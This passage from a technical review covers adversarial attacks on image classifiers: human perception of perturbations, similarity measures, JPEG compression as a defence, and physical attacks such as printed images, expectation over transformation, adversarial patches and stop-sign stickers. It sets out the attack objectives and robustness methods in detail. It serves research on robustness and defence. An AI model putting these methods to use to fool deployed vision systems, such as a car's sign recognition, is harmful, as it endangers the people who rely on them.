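Everyone in these detection studies knew that some images might be altered, so the results probably overstate how often a website moderator or an ordinary user would notice the changes. The task itself also seems to make people suspicious. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, participants who saw the two subtlest attacks gave real photographs lower ratings too, 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in the other four groups.

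None of the experiments in this section tested whether people notice an attack without being prompted. A direct test would show attacked pictures to people for some other purpose and ask afterwards whether anything had looked wrong. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) left to future work the similar question of whether airport security officers would notice people in disguises meant to mislead a surveillance system.

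### Influencing a judgement

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations built for neural networks also mislead people. They attacked ten networks at once, some with an added layer that imitates the eye's blurred peripheral vision. Their 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast noise, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255 of the full range, a limit deliberately set high enough for the changes to be noticeable. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the picture.

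Most participants were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables. In another condition, neither answer was correct, so participants might have to choose between cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" at a budget of 40/255. They chose the attacker's class more than half the time in all three groups, which shows that the perturbations did more than degrade the images.

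*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for what appears to be the same data, since the participant counts match. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66, a medium effect. When 50 other people did the cat-and-dog task with no time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that such large perturbations may work partly by hiding useful detail.

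They therefore ran three more experiments with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and unlimited viewing time, each with nearly 400 people. Participants saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose differently when asked about cats than when asked about trucks, so they weren't simply picking the noisier image.

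Averaged over all budgets, people chose the attacker's class 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The bias grew with the budget. At a budget of 2/255, Cohen's d was between 0.18 and 0.20, and people in the omelette-style experiment made the choice the attacker wanted 52% of the time. A neural network not used to build the perturbations made that choice 85.3% of the time.

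The effect is therefore real but very small, and appears only when people must choose between two nearly identical pictures. People made few errors when classifying single images, even with perturbations of 16/255. Veerabadran and colleagues also found no good evidence that conspicuous perturbations, such as textures added to a plain sky, influenced people more than subtler ones did.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by contrast, found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and other details of the design. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to be educated guessing from superficial features such as colour. The two results are compatible, because a bias of two percentage points is almost indistinguishable from chance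 unless a study collects many answers.

### Equal distance and unequal appearance

Sharif and colleagues tested whether images at the same mathematical distance from an original look equally similar to it. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, with no reported time limit. Each participant saw unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, or images altered to fool people as well. Within each row of the table, the two kinds of alteration were equal or nearly equal in size.

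| Images and size of change | Participants | Correct on unaltered images | Correct when the attack targets networks | Correct when it also targets people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4–5% of pixels changed on average | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Small photographs, Euclidean size 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Small photographs, maximum change 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A person can turn one digit into another by editing a few well-chosen pixels, but the digit stays readable when the same number of changes are scattered. For the photographs, an algorithm adjusted the perturbation to produce either high or low visual similarity while keeping its size fixed. Both budgets were large. A maximum change of 0.1 is 25.5/255, and a Euclidean size of 6, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, is about 28/255 per value. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a budget of 8/255 can make people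 mislabel photographs.

The norms can also be large for changes that people barely notice. Sharif and colleagues point out that a slightly rotated or shifted photograph looks almost the same as the original but is very far from it in Euclidean distance.

#### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small matching windows of two images for brightness, contrast and pattern, then averages the results. Identical images score 1. Because the windows must line up, SSIM is very sensitive to small movements. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, an image of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original after being slightly rotated and shifted. A portrait scored 0.95 after another person's face was swapped in, but only 0.87 after random noise was added. SSIM can therefore miss a change that matters a great deal to a viewer if most of the picture's structure stays in place.

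#### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the activations that two images produce in a neural network. The software records the activations in several layers and rescales them to length 1 at each position, so that only their pattern counts. It then adjusts for layer size and takes the Euclidean distance between the two sets.

In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different, and did better than SSIM or Euclidean distance. Two of the seven attacks searched for the most damaging image within a fixed LPIPS distance, so the test included attempts to exploit the measure. At equal visibility, these two attacks were more successful than the other five.

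The 0.94 is a correlation between averages for each attack and budget, so it shows that LPIPS can rank attacks by visibility, but not that it can predict whether someone will spot the change in a particular photograph. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare a picture with its original on individual images. The best measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation with human ratings above 0.3, and its correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks. When they combined eight automatic quality scores into one ranking, the attack that people found most obvious came first.

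Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports that neither SSIM nor distances inside a deep network match people's judgements. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues published a set of human ratings so that others could develop better measures.

### Colour, texture and screens

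Equal changes in red, green and blue values don't look equally large. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) illustrates this with a bright green square. Random changes of up to 15 steps out of 255 are visible in the square's green values but not in its blue values.

They used this in an attack by replacing the Euclidean penalty in the Carlini-Wagner method with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. As a rough guide, *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) says that people can't see a CIEDE2000 difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and can see one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

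On 1,000 photographs, the new penalty raised the average maximum change from 8.45 to 15.57 steps and the Euclidean size by a third, but reduced the total colour difference by 41%. An iterated gradient sign attack had a maximum change of 1.59 steps, but its total colour difference was nearly three times that of the original Carlini-Wagner attack because it altered so many pixels.

Zhao and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible but didn't test whether people could see them. Their totals, spread evenly over each image, come to about 0.4 per pixel for the original Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.2 for the new version. Both are well below 1, so the original attack may already have been hard to see. Zhao and colleagues expected the colour penalty to matter most for high-confidence attacks, which need larger changes.

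Texture also affects visibility, because a strong pattern makes a faint one on top of it harder to see. Vision scientists call this masking. Suppose neighbouring pixels differ by one or two steps in a clear sky and by 40 in foliage. A perturbation of 8/255 is then several times larger than the variation in the sky and appears as grain, but it is only a fifth of the variation in the foliage, where it is harder to see.

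Attackers can exploit masking. The attack in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) mostly avoids smooth regions, and Zhao and colleagues tried a version of their attack that puts more of the change where pixel values already vary. Some attacks match their changes to an image's texture, partly to resist JPEG compression. Colour can help hide changes in smooth, strongly coloured areas, but Zhao and colleagues say that neither their method nor ordinary perturbations work well in smooth, greyish ones. Changes are therefore hard to hide in an overcast sky, for example. Elsayed and colleagues say that a small change can also look larger in dark regions.

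Viewing distance also affects whether a perturbation is visible. In the brief-viewing experiment, a 256-pixel image was 15.24 cm wide and 61 cm from the viewer, giving about 18 pixels per degree of visual angle. At that distance, a one-pixel checkerboard repeats nine times per degree, which is easy to resolve if the contrast is high enough. From four times as far away, it repeats 36 times per degree, slightly finer than normal eyesight can resolve even at full contrast. The viewer can then no longer see the perturbation, although the pixel values given to the classifier are unchanged.

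Zooming in has the opposite effect. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) enlarges images from 28 or 32 pixels wide to 256 and repeats pixels instead of smoothing between them, so each original pixel becomes a block eight or nine screen pixels wide. Noise that would look like fine grain in a large photograph looks like coarse blocks here. All participants see the same magnification, which many online studies can't ensure. Fazlija and colleagues, for example, excluded phones and tablets but could not control the resolution of people's monitors.

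## Compression tests with attacks that ignore it

The oldest tests of compression as a defence use unaware attacks, in which researchers attack a classifier first and compress the image afterwards. Two groups tried this independently in 2016. Kurakin and colleagues tested several JPEG qualities along with blur and noise. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) kept the quality at 75 and varied the size of the perturbation.

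### Three budgets at one quality

Dziugaite and colleagues tested OverFeat, an early eight-layer ImageNet classifier, on ImageNet validation images. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, cropped it to the central 221-by-221 square and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at budgets of 1/255, 5/255 and 10/255. At each stage they recorded the probability OverFeat gave to its original top label.

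In one example, OverFeat classified a photograph as an agama, a kind of lizard, with 99% confidence. After a perturbation of 1/255, it classified the photograph as a rock crab with 93% confidence. After JPEG compression, it classified the photograph as an agama again, with 96% confidence.

Across all clean images, the original top label had an average probability of 0.61, and OverFeat was right 58% of the time. The table shows how the attack and compression changed both figures.

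| Budget | Probability, attacked | Probability after JPEG | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression restored about 71% of the lost accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget, 32% at the middle one and 16% at the largest. Dziugaite and colleagues thought even their largest perturbations were barely visible, so they didn't consider JPEG a solution.

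They hypothesized that natural images occupy a small region of the space of all possible pixel arrays. A classifier learns sensible answers inside that region, but its training doesn't control what it does outside, and attacks exploit this. Nobody knows how to describe the region exactly, but nearly all training photographs were JPEGs, so the set of JPEG images must contain it. Compressing an attacked image moves it back into that larger set, which should remove the perturbation if it points straight out of the set.

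The results only partly support the idea that JPEG compression returns attacked images to the natural region. If it did, attacked images should have the same probabilities as clean images after both are compressed, but their probabilities were lower even at a perturbation size of 1/255. The test images were also no longer strictly JPEGs, because Dziugaite and colleagues had rescaled them before the attack.

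They also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. For each image attacked at 1/255, they randomly shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG had made and added them to the attacked image, so the changes had the same sizes but fell in different places. Accuracy was 7% on these images, compared with 23% on attacked images left alone and 48% on compressed ones, so JPEG doesn't help simply by disturbing the picture. This agrees with the earlier calculation that errors unrelated to a classifier's weights can't cancel an aligned perturbation. It doesn't show that the projection hypothesis is right, though, because JPEG might just be removing weak fine patterns, and shuffling would spoil that too.

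Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, worked out how coarse JPEG's rounding must be to guarantee that it removes a perturbation. If no value in an 8-by-8 block changes by more than ε, no cosine coefficient changes by more than 8ε. A rounding step larger than 16ε then returns every coefficient to its old value, provided the clean picture was already compressed with the same steps. The step must exceed 16 for a budget of 1/255 and 160 for a budget of 10/255, and 160 is more than any entry in the standard's example table for brightness. This is a worst case, since most perturbations spread over many coefficients and move each one much less.

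### Quality levels and retraining

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs rescaled to 48 by 48 pixels. They attacked the networks with FGSM and DeepFool, then compressed the attacked images at different quality levels. They measured the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the network misclassified after compression.

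As compression became stronger, this share fell and then started to rise again. Das and colleagues suggest that beyond that point JPEG artefacts cause the network to make mistakes. Heavy compression clearly reduced accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images but reduced it much less on the traffic signs. Das and colleagues attribute this difference to the small size of CIFAR-10 images. A 32-by-32 image has only 16 JPEG blocks, so coarse rounding within each block can destroy much of the object.

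DeepFool's success on CIFAR-10 dropped most steeply at quality 100, where every rounding step is 1 and JPEG hardly compresses the image. Das and colleagues suspected that the chroma channels explained the drop, because their encoder shrank these channels at every quality setting and DeepFool may put much of its perturbation there. Compressing at quality 100 with full-size chroma channels would test this idea.

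DeepFool's perturbations are easy to undo because the attack stops as soon as the image crosses the border between two classes, as Das notes in *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* (2017), a blog post about the experiment. If the border is flat there, a random disturbance will push the image back about half the time, so even shuffled noise could undo up to half of these attacks without removing any of the perturbation. FGSM images often lie well past the border, which is probably why shuffled noise didn't help OverFeat.

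Das and colleagues retrained each network on compressed images to reduce the harm from JPEG's artefacts. They made nine versions, one for each quality from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10, and started each from the previous version's weights to save time. The version trained at quality 20 did best on images of that quality and worst on images of quality 100. Attacks computed on the original network transferred less well to versions trained on heavier compression.

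Finally, they had all nine versions classify each image at all nine quality levels and took the majority of the 81 votes. The budgets in the table are about 5/255 for CIFAR-10 and 20/255 for the traffic signs.

| Images | Attack | Accuracy of original network | Accuracy of 81 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.02 | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
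| Traffic signs | None | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| Traffic signs | FGSM, 0.08 | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| Traffic signs | DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

These gains are large, and clean accuracy didn't suffer. But the attacks targeted the original network, so the voting networks only faced transferred perturbations. The table also doesn't separate the effect of compression from those of retraining and voting. Das and colleagues did attack the networks one at a time and found that most of the others were largely unaffected, but they didn't attack the vote as a whole. They suggested that the defender could switch to a different set of compression qualities if an attacker learned of the scheme. They later developed the idea into SHIELD, which adds random choices.

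*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) found a similar benefit from retraining alone. Under FGSM at 0.02, a network retrained on images in the newer JPEG2000 format had an accuracy of 81.59%, compared with 62.72% for the original network. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 90.27% compared with 91.39%.

### JPEG and JPEG2000

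JPEG2000 uses a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail without cutting the picture into 8-by-8 blocks, so it leaves no visible block edges. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) expected JPEG2000 to be a better defence than JPEG for this reason. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using FGSM at 5/255, 10/255 and 20/255 and iterative FGSM at 15/255.

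For a fair comparison between JPEG and JPEG2000, each attacked image was compressed to a fixed peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of average squared error in decibels. A PSNR of 31 dB means a typical error of about 7 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and 23 dB means about 18. Four attacks at four PSNR levels gave 16 comparisons. JPEG2000 gave the higher accuracy in nine and JPEG in six, with one tie. Ten of the 16 gaps were under 2.5 percentage points, which is a small difference for a test on 1,000 images. The largest gap, 13 points, favoured JPEG2000.

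Accuracy differed more between the formats when Aydemir and colleagues made the files as small as their software allowed. It was between 43% and 63% with JPEG2000 and between 23% and 48% with JPEG. But the JPEG2000 files were about 5 KB and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5 KB, so the images weren't compressed by the same amount. Aydemir and colleagues conclude that JPEG2000 is better, although they concede in their discussion that this doesn't hold at equal PSNR.

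The PSNR figures also help explain why large perturbations survive. Aydemir and colleagues measured PSNR against the attacked image, so a compressed copy with a high PSNR has kept most of the perturbation. Removing all of an FGSM perturbation of 20/255 would require an error of about 20 steps, but the strongest of the four settings allowed only 18, and accuracy rose from 26.6% to at most 36.1%. At 5/255, every setting allowed an error larger than the perturbation, and accuracy rose from 22.1% to as much as 57.7%.

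Before compression, the iterated attack was much stronger than FGSM, leaving an accuracy of only 1.6%. JPEG raised accuracy to 45.2% at 25 dB, but to only 3.1% at 31 dB. An attack can evidently be very effective on one exact image and still be easy to undo with heavy enough compression.

### The same design in 2026

Researchers still run this kind of test. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then applied JPEG, which raised accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%. A table in the paper lists 10.03% for what seems to be the same attack without compression, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

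Compression can stop even some visible patches. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) put a patch covering about 2% of the view from a simulated robot's wrist camera. A model controlled the robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Without compression, the patch made the model fail almost every task it could otherwise do. JPEG at quality 75 or above left the patch largely effective on two of four groups of tasks. At about quality 50 and below, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 12% on three groups, but it levelled off at 16% to 21% on the fourth, which had the longest tasks. A patch can therefore fail under compression even when the attacker can choose its pixel values freely, perhaps because an attacker who ignores compression has no reason to avoid fine patterns.

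One recent result is hard to reconcile with the others. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) attacked 500 images with FGSM and found that JPEG at quality 50 restored accuracy to only 22% on a ResNet-50 and 18% on MobileNetV2, a network designed for small devices. They used their smallest perturbation budget, 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about an eighth of one pixel step. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers should already erase such a perturbation, so the low accuracy may reflect a problem in how the experiment handled the images. Mukta and colleagues report that input scaling distorted the image-quality figures for a third network, EfficientNetB0.

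#### Filters on thyroid ultrasound

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, applied the design to a U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules in ultrasound images. They didn't test compression, but their blur and median filters also remove fine detail. They scored the model with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the radiologist's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

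The attacker could see only the model's predicted outlines and had 500 queries per clip. The first attack imitated speckle, the natural grain of ultrasound, and concentrated it near the edge of the predicted nodule. The second used a Fourier transform to shift the phases of the middle frequencies, which contain much of the tissue texture. Both tried random settings in search of the lowest Dice score.

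The first of three defences averaged the model's predictions over five randomly rescaled and blurred copies. The second applied a fixed Gaussian blur and then a 3-by-3 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The third combined predictions from five copies with random shifts, scaling, blur, noise and brightness changes, giving more weight to predictions that agreed with the majority. The table gives average Dice scores on 31 test clips.

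| Defence | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Random rescaling and blur | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed blur and median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Five varied copies, weighted | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The defences recovered between 28% and 36% of the performance lost to the speckle attack, and the fixed filter recovered the most. None produced a statistically significant gain against the frequency attack, although 31 clips are too few to rule out a modest one.

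The fixed filter's blur removes mostly the finest patterns. In these 256-pixel images, it leaves about 89% of the strength of a wave that repeats 20 times across the picture, 65% at 38 repeats and 4% at 102. The frequency attack covered bands that began at 5 to 38 repeats and ended at 38 to 102, so much of it would pass through the filter. The attack also scrambled the image's existing texture, and no filter can restore the original arrangement.

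The filter's effect on clean images is another reason to doubt its benefit. On unattacked clips, it raised recall (the share of the true nodule that the model found) from 0.76 to 0.81 and lowered precision (the share of the predicted area that was nodule) from 0.81 to 0.76. Under the frequency attack, it raised recall from 0.68 to 0.75 and lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.67. The filter seems to make the model draw larger outlines whether or not there is an attack. Under the speckle attack, recall rose by 0.14 and precision also rose slightly, so the filter probably did remove some of the damage in that case.

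Dietrich and McShannon call the loss of accuracy on clean images negligible, and the Dice score supports this, since it fell by no more than 0.0031. But with the fixed filter, a measure of the distance between the predicted and true edges rose from about 33 to 41 pixels. That increase might matter to a doctor who needs the exact border of a nodule.

### The cost on clean images

A defender normally doesn't know which images are attacks, so they have to compress them all. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes a major limitation of this defense, which is that heavy compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while light compression often fails to remove the perturbation.

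Liu and colleagues tested a MobileNet trained on high-quality ImageNet pictures. Lowering image quality from 100 to 50 reduced its clean accuracy by about 8%, and FGSM still succeeded 62% of the time. Evans and colleagues found that at quality 25, a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.1% to 66.3% and a ResNet-18's from 67.3% to 54.7%. Two vision transformers lost less, about 9 and 10 points.

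Mukta and colleagues report larger losses for EfficientNetB0, of 9 points at quality 90, 16 at quality 75 and 20 at quality 50. Apart from the scaling problem, they kept only images that all three of their networks classified correctly. Compression could therefore only turn right answers into wrong ones, which exaggerates the loss.

The value of compression as a defense depends on how common attacks are. Suppose compression lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points on clean images and raises it by 25 points on attacked ones. It then reduces total errors only if more than 24% of images are attacks, which would be an exceptionally high share for an ordinary website. A defender might still accept the lower accuracy on clean images, because one error chosen by an attacker can do more harm than many accidental ones.

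The best setting also depends on the task. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly helped attacked detectors of AI-generated images, but heavier compression did more harm than good. For the robot controller, Tae and Lee found that the success rate on clean inputs stayed between 71% and 100% down to quality 10.

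Retraining on compressed images is one way to reduce the accuracy lost to compression. In *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) instead compressed different parts of the picture by different amounts. Because perturbations often cover the background as much as the object, they used a neural network to locate likely objects, kept those regions at high quality and compressed the rest heavily. Attacks also misled the locating network, so they had to average its output over several slightly altered copies of the picture. They report that the method restored more correct classifications than ordinary JPEG, but an attacker who knew about it could concentrate the perturbation on the object.

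### Attackers who know about the compression

Every recovery figure so far comes from tests against an attacker who didn't plan for the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the same perturbation or look for a better one, so robust accuracy under an unaware attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy under an informed one. These tests can therefore show that a defence is weak, but not that it is secure. This also applies to the gray-box results of Guo and colleagues.

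Tests with attacks that ignore compression show only what happens when a website recompresses an adversarial image whose maker never considered compression. Even in these tests, the order of the steps matters. When Evans and colleagues compressed the CIFAR-100 images before attacking them, accuracy fell to 8.46%, because nothing removed the new perturbation.

Two of the 2026 studies repeated their tests with attackers who accounted for the defense. When Tae and Lee included JPEG in computing their patch, its success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%, still far below its rate without compression. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked simulated robots and other controllers that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Against attacks that ignored the defense, JPEG and median filtering restored more of the lost performance than random noise did. But they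 also lost more of their benefit when the attacker accounted for them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to JPEG and median filtering being fixed operations that an attacker can model.

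## Printed images, patches and stickers

Printing an image and photographing the print alters it in more ways than JPEG compression does. The printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs fine detail, the sensor adds noise, and the distance and angle change from one photo to the next. A perturbation has to survive all these changes to fool a classifier that uses a camera, and in 2017 researchers disagreed sharply about whether an attacker could make one that did.

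### Photographs of printed attacks

Kurakin and colleagues tested three attacks on the Inception v3 classifier in 2016: the fast gradient sign method, a basic iterative version of it, and an iterative attack aimed at the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for the image. They printed clean and attacked images in pairs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the pages with a handheld Nexus 5x phone, under ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight in front. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and cut out each image at its original size. None of the attacks was designed to account for the camera's effects on the image.

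For each attack and budget, the experiment used two sets of 102 images, one drawn at random and one prefiltered. The prefiltered set contained only images that the model classified correctly when clean and misclassified with at least 80% confidence when attacked. It represents an attacker who can choose which picture to print. The table gives the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that failed once the images were photographed.

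| Attack | Budget | Random images | Prefiltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 16/255 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast method | 2/255 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16/255 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 2/255 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely class | 16/255 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely class | 2/255 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Before printing, the least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest. With perturbations of 16/255, the model classified 1.0% of random images correctly under this attack, compared with 36.3% under the fast method. After the images were printed and photographed, the fast method was the stronger of the two, as accuracy stayed at 36.4% under it but rose to 60.0% under the least-likely-class attack.

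Kurakin and colleagues think the iterative perturbations were too subtle to survive printing and photographing. Iterative attacks can exploit the model's response to one exact arrangement of pixels, which this process disturbs. The prefiltered images fit this explanation, because choosing images that the model misclassified with high confidence helped the fast method but made the iterative attacks more fragile. Iterative attacks may reach high confidence through especially fine adjustments.

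The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the iterative attacks often use less than their full budget. At 16/255, the fast method changes nearly every value by the full 16. The iterative attacks took 20 steps of 1, so a value changes by 16 only if at least 18 steps go in the same direction. If the directions were random, the typical change would be about 4.5. Photographing undid 46.7% of the fast method's attacks at 4/255 and 33.3% at 8/255, and the basic iterative attack at 16/255 fell between the two. Smaller changes could therefore explain much of why the basic iterative attack survived less often than the fast method at 16/255. They explain the least-likely-class attack's results less convincingly, because photographing undid more of its attacks at 16/255 than of the fast method's at 2/255.

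Each attack's destruction rate is also measured on different images. At 16/255, the fast method changed the model's answer from right to wrong on only about half of the random images, presumably those the model was least sure of. The least-likely-class attack succeeded on nearly every image the model had classified correctly, including easy ones that the model is more likely to classify correctly again. The prefiltered sets show the same difference, with the model recognising 95.8% of the clean photos in the least-likely-class set but only 81.8% in the fast-method set.

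To find out which part of the process undid the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues applied five changes separately to 1,000 attacked images at 16/255. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. The fast method was again the hardest to undo. This suggests that photographed attacks fail more because of lost fine detail than because of changes in lighting.

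### The dispute over distance and angle

Kurakin and colleagues had photographed flat pages from straight ahead. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's camera records a road sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. If a perturbation works at only one distance, most video frames will be classified correctly, and a majority vote over the frames will identify the sign.

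They attacked photographs of stop signs with a budget of 51/255, which is plainly visible, then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the target, an object detector called YOLO, detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres it detected 28% and 27%, but it was missing most of the clean signs at that distance, which left little room for an attack to show an effect.

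Their own results also included a counterexample, an attack that worked better from further away. It used the fast method against a traffic-sign classifier, and its perturbations were coarser than their others. Detection fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with a fall from 67% to 30% for clean signs. They also drove a car towards a real stop sign covered with printed stop signs. In one run, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others.

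Lu and colleagues had shown that existing attacks failed, but they had not tried to build one that allowed for distance. Athalye (2017) did so within days, in an OpenAI post titled *Robust adversarial inputs*. He agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile, and showed that enlarging an attacked picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 restored the right label. He then computed a perturbation over many random scales, and the classifier still labeled the cat a "desktop computer" at all of them. When he added rotations, shifts and noise to the computation, the resulting picture still fooled the classifier under those changes too.

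#### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the method expectation over transformation. For an original image x and a wanted label y*, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

The transformation t is drawn at random from a set T, which might include every zoom, rotation and lighting condition the attacker expects, and E is the average over those draws. The first term rewards images that receive the wanted label after transformation. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look like roughly equal colour differences. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. At each step, the attacker samples some transformations, averages the gradients computed through them and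 adjusts the image.

The logarithm strongly favours perturbations that work under all viewing conditions. Suppose there are only two viewing distances. A perturbation that gives the wanted label a probability of 0.99 at one distance and 0.01 at the other has an average log probability of about −2.3. One that gives the label 0.6 at both distances averages about −0.5, so the method selects it, even though the label's probability is much lower at the first distance.

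Athalye and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs this way, allowing for scales from 0.9 to 1.4, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. On average, Inception v3 gave the attackers' target label for 96.4% of new random transformations. The method also defeats defences that resize images at random.

For solid objects, they treated the rendering of a three-dimensional model as one more transformation and altered the object's surface colours. Because colour printing was inaccurate, they also multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They then printed two objects and took 100 photos of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photos and as a turtle in 2%. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59% and as a baseball in 10%. Although the sample was small,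 it disproved the idea that changing the viewpoint always defeats a physical attack.

Robustness makes the perturbation more visible. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation, and that objects need a larger one than flat images do. The average colour distance per pixel was about 100 times greater for their simulated objects than for their photographs. They describe many of their results as imperceptible and others as noticeable. The OpenAI cats show the same effect. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (October 2017) noted that the cat made robust to scale had only slightly blurred fur, while the one made robust to rotation as well had obviously been tampered with.

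The method also cannot make a perturbation survive every transformation. Replacing every pixel with a random value, for example, would destroy any perturbation along with the picture.

### Patches and stickers

If a perturbation has to be visible to survive a camera, an attacker may as well stop trying to hide it. Brown and colleagues used expectation over transformation to compute their patch. They computed one version on five ImageNet classifiers together. For a black-box test, they computed another on four classifiers and used it to attack the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the patch at making the models output "toaster".

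According to *Adversarial Patch*, the attack works because an ImageNet photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a classifier learns to pick out the most prominent object. The patch is computed to be more prominent to the model than any real object. When the researchers printed the patch and put it on a table beside a banana, the classifier's answer changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. This was a demonstration on one scene and doesn't give a success rate. The printed patch also fooled a phone app that the researchers had not used to compute it, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

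Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, measured success on real stop signs. Their method minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + N + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

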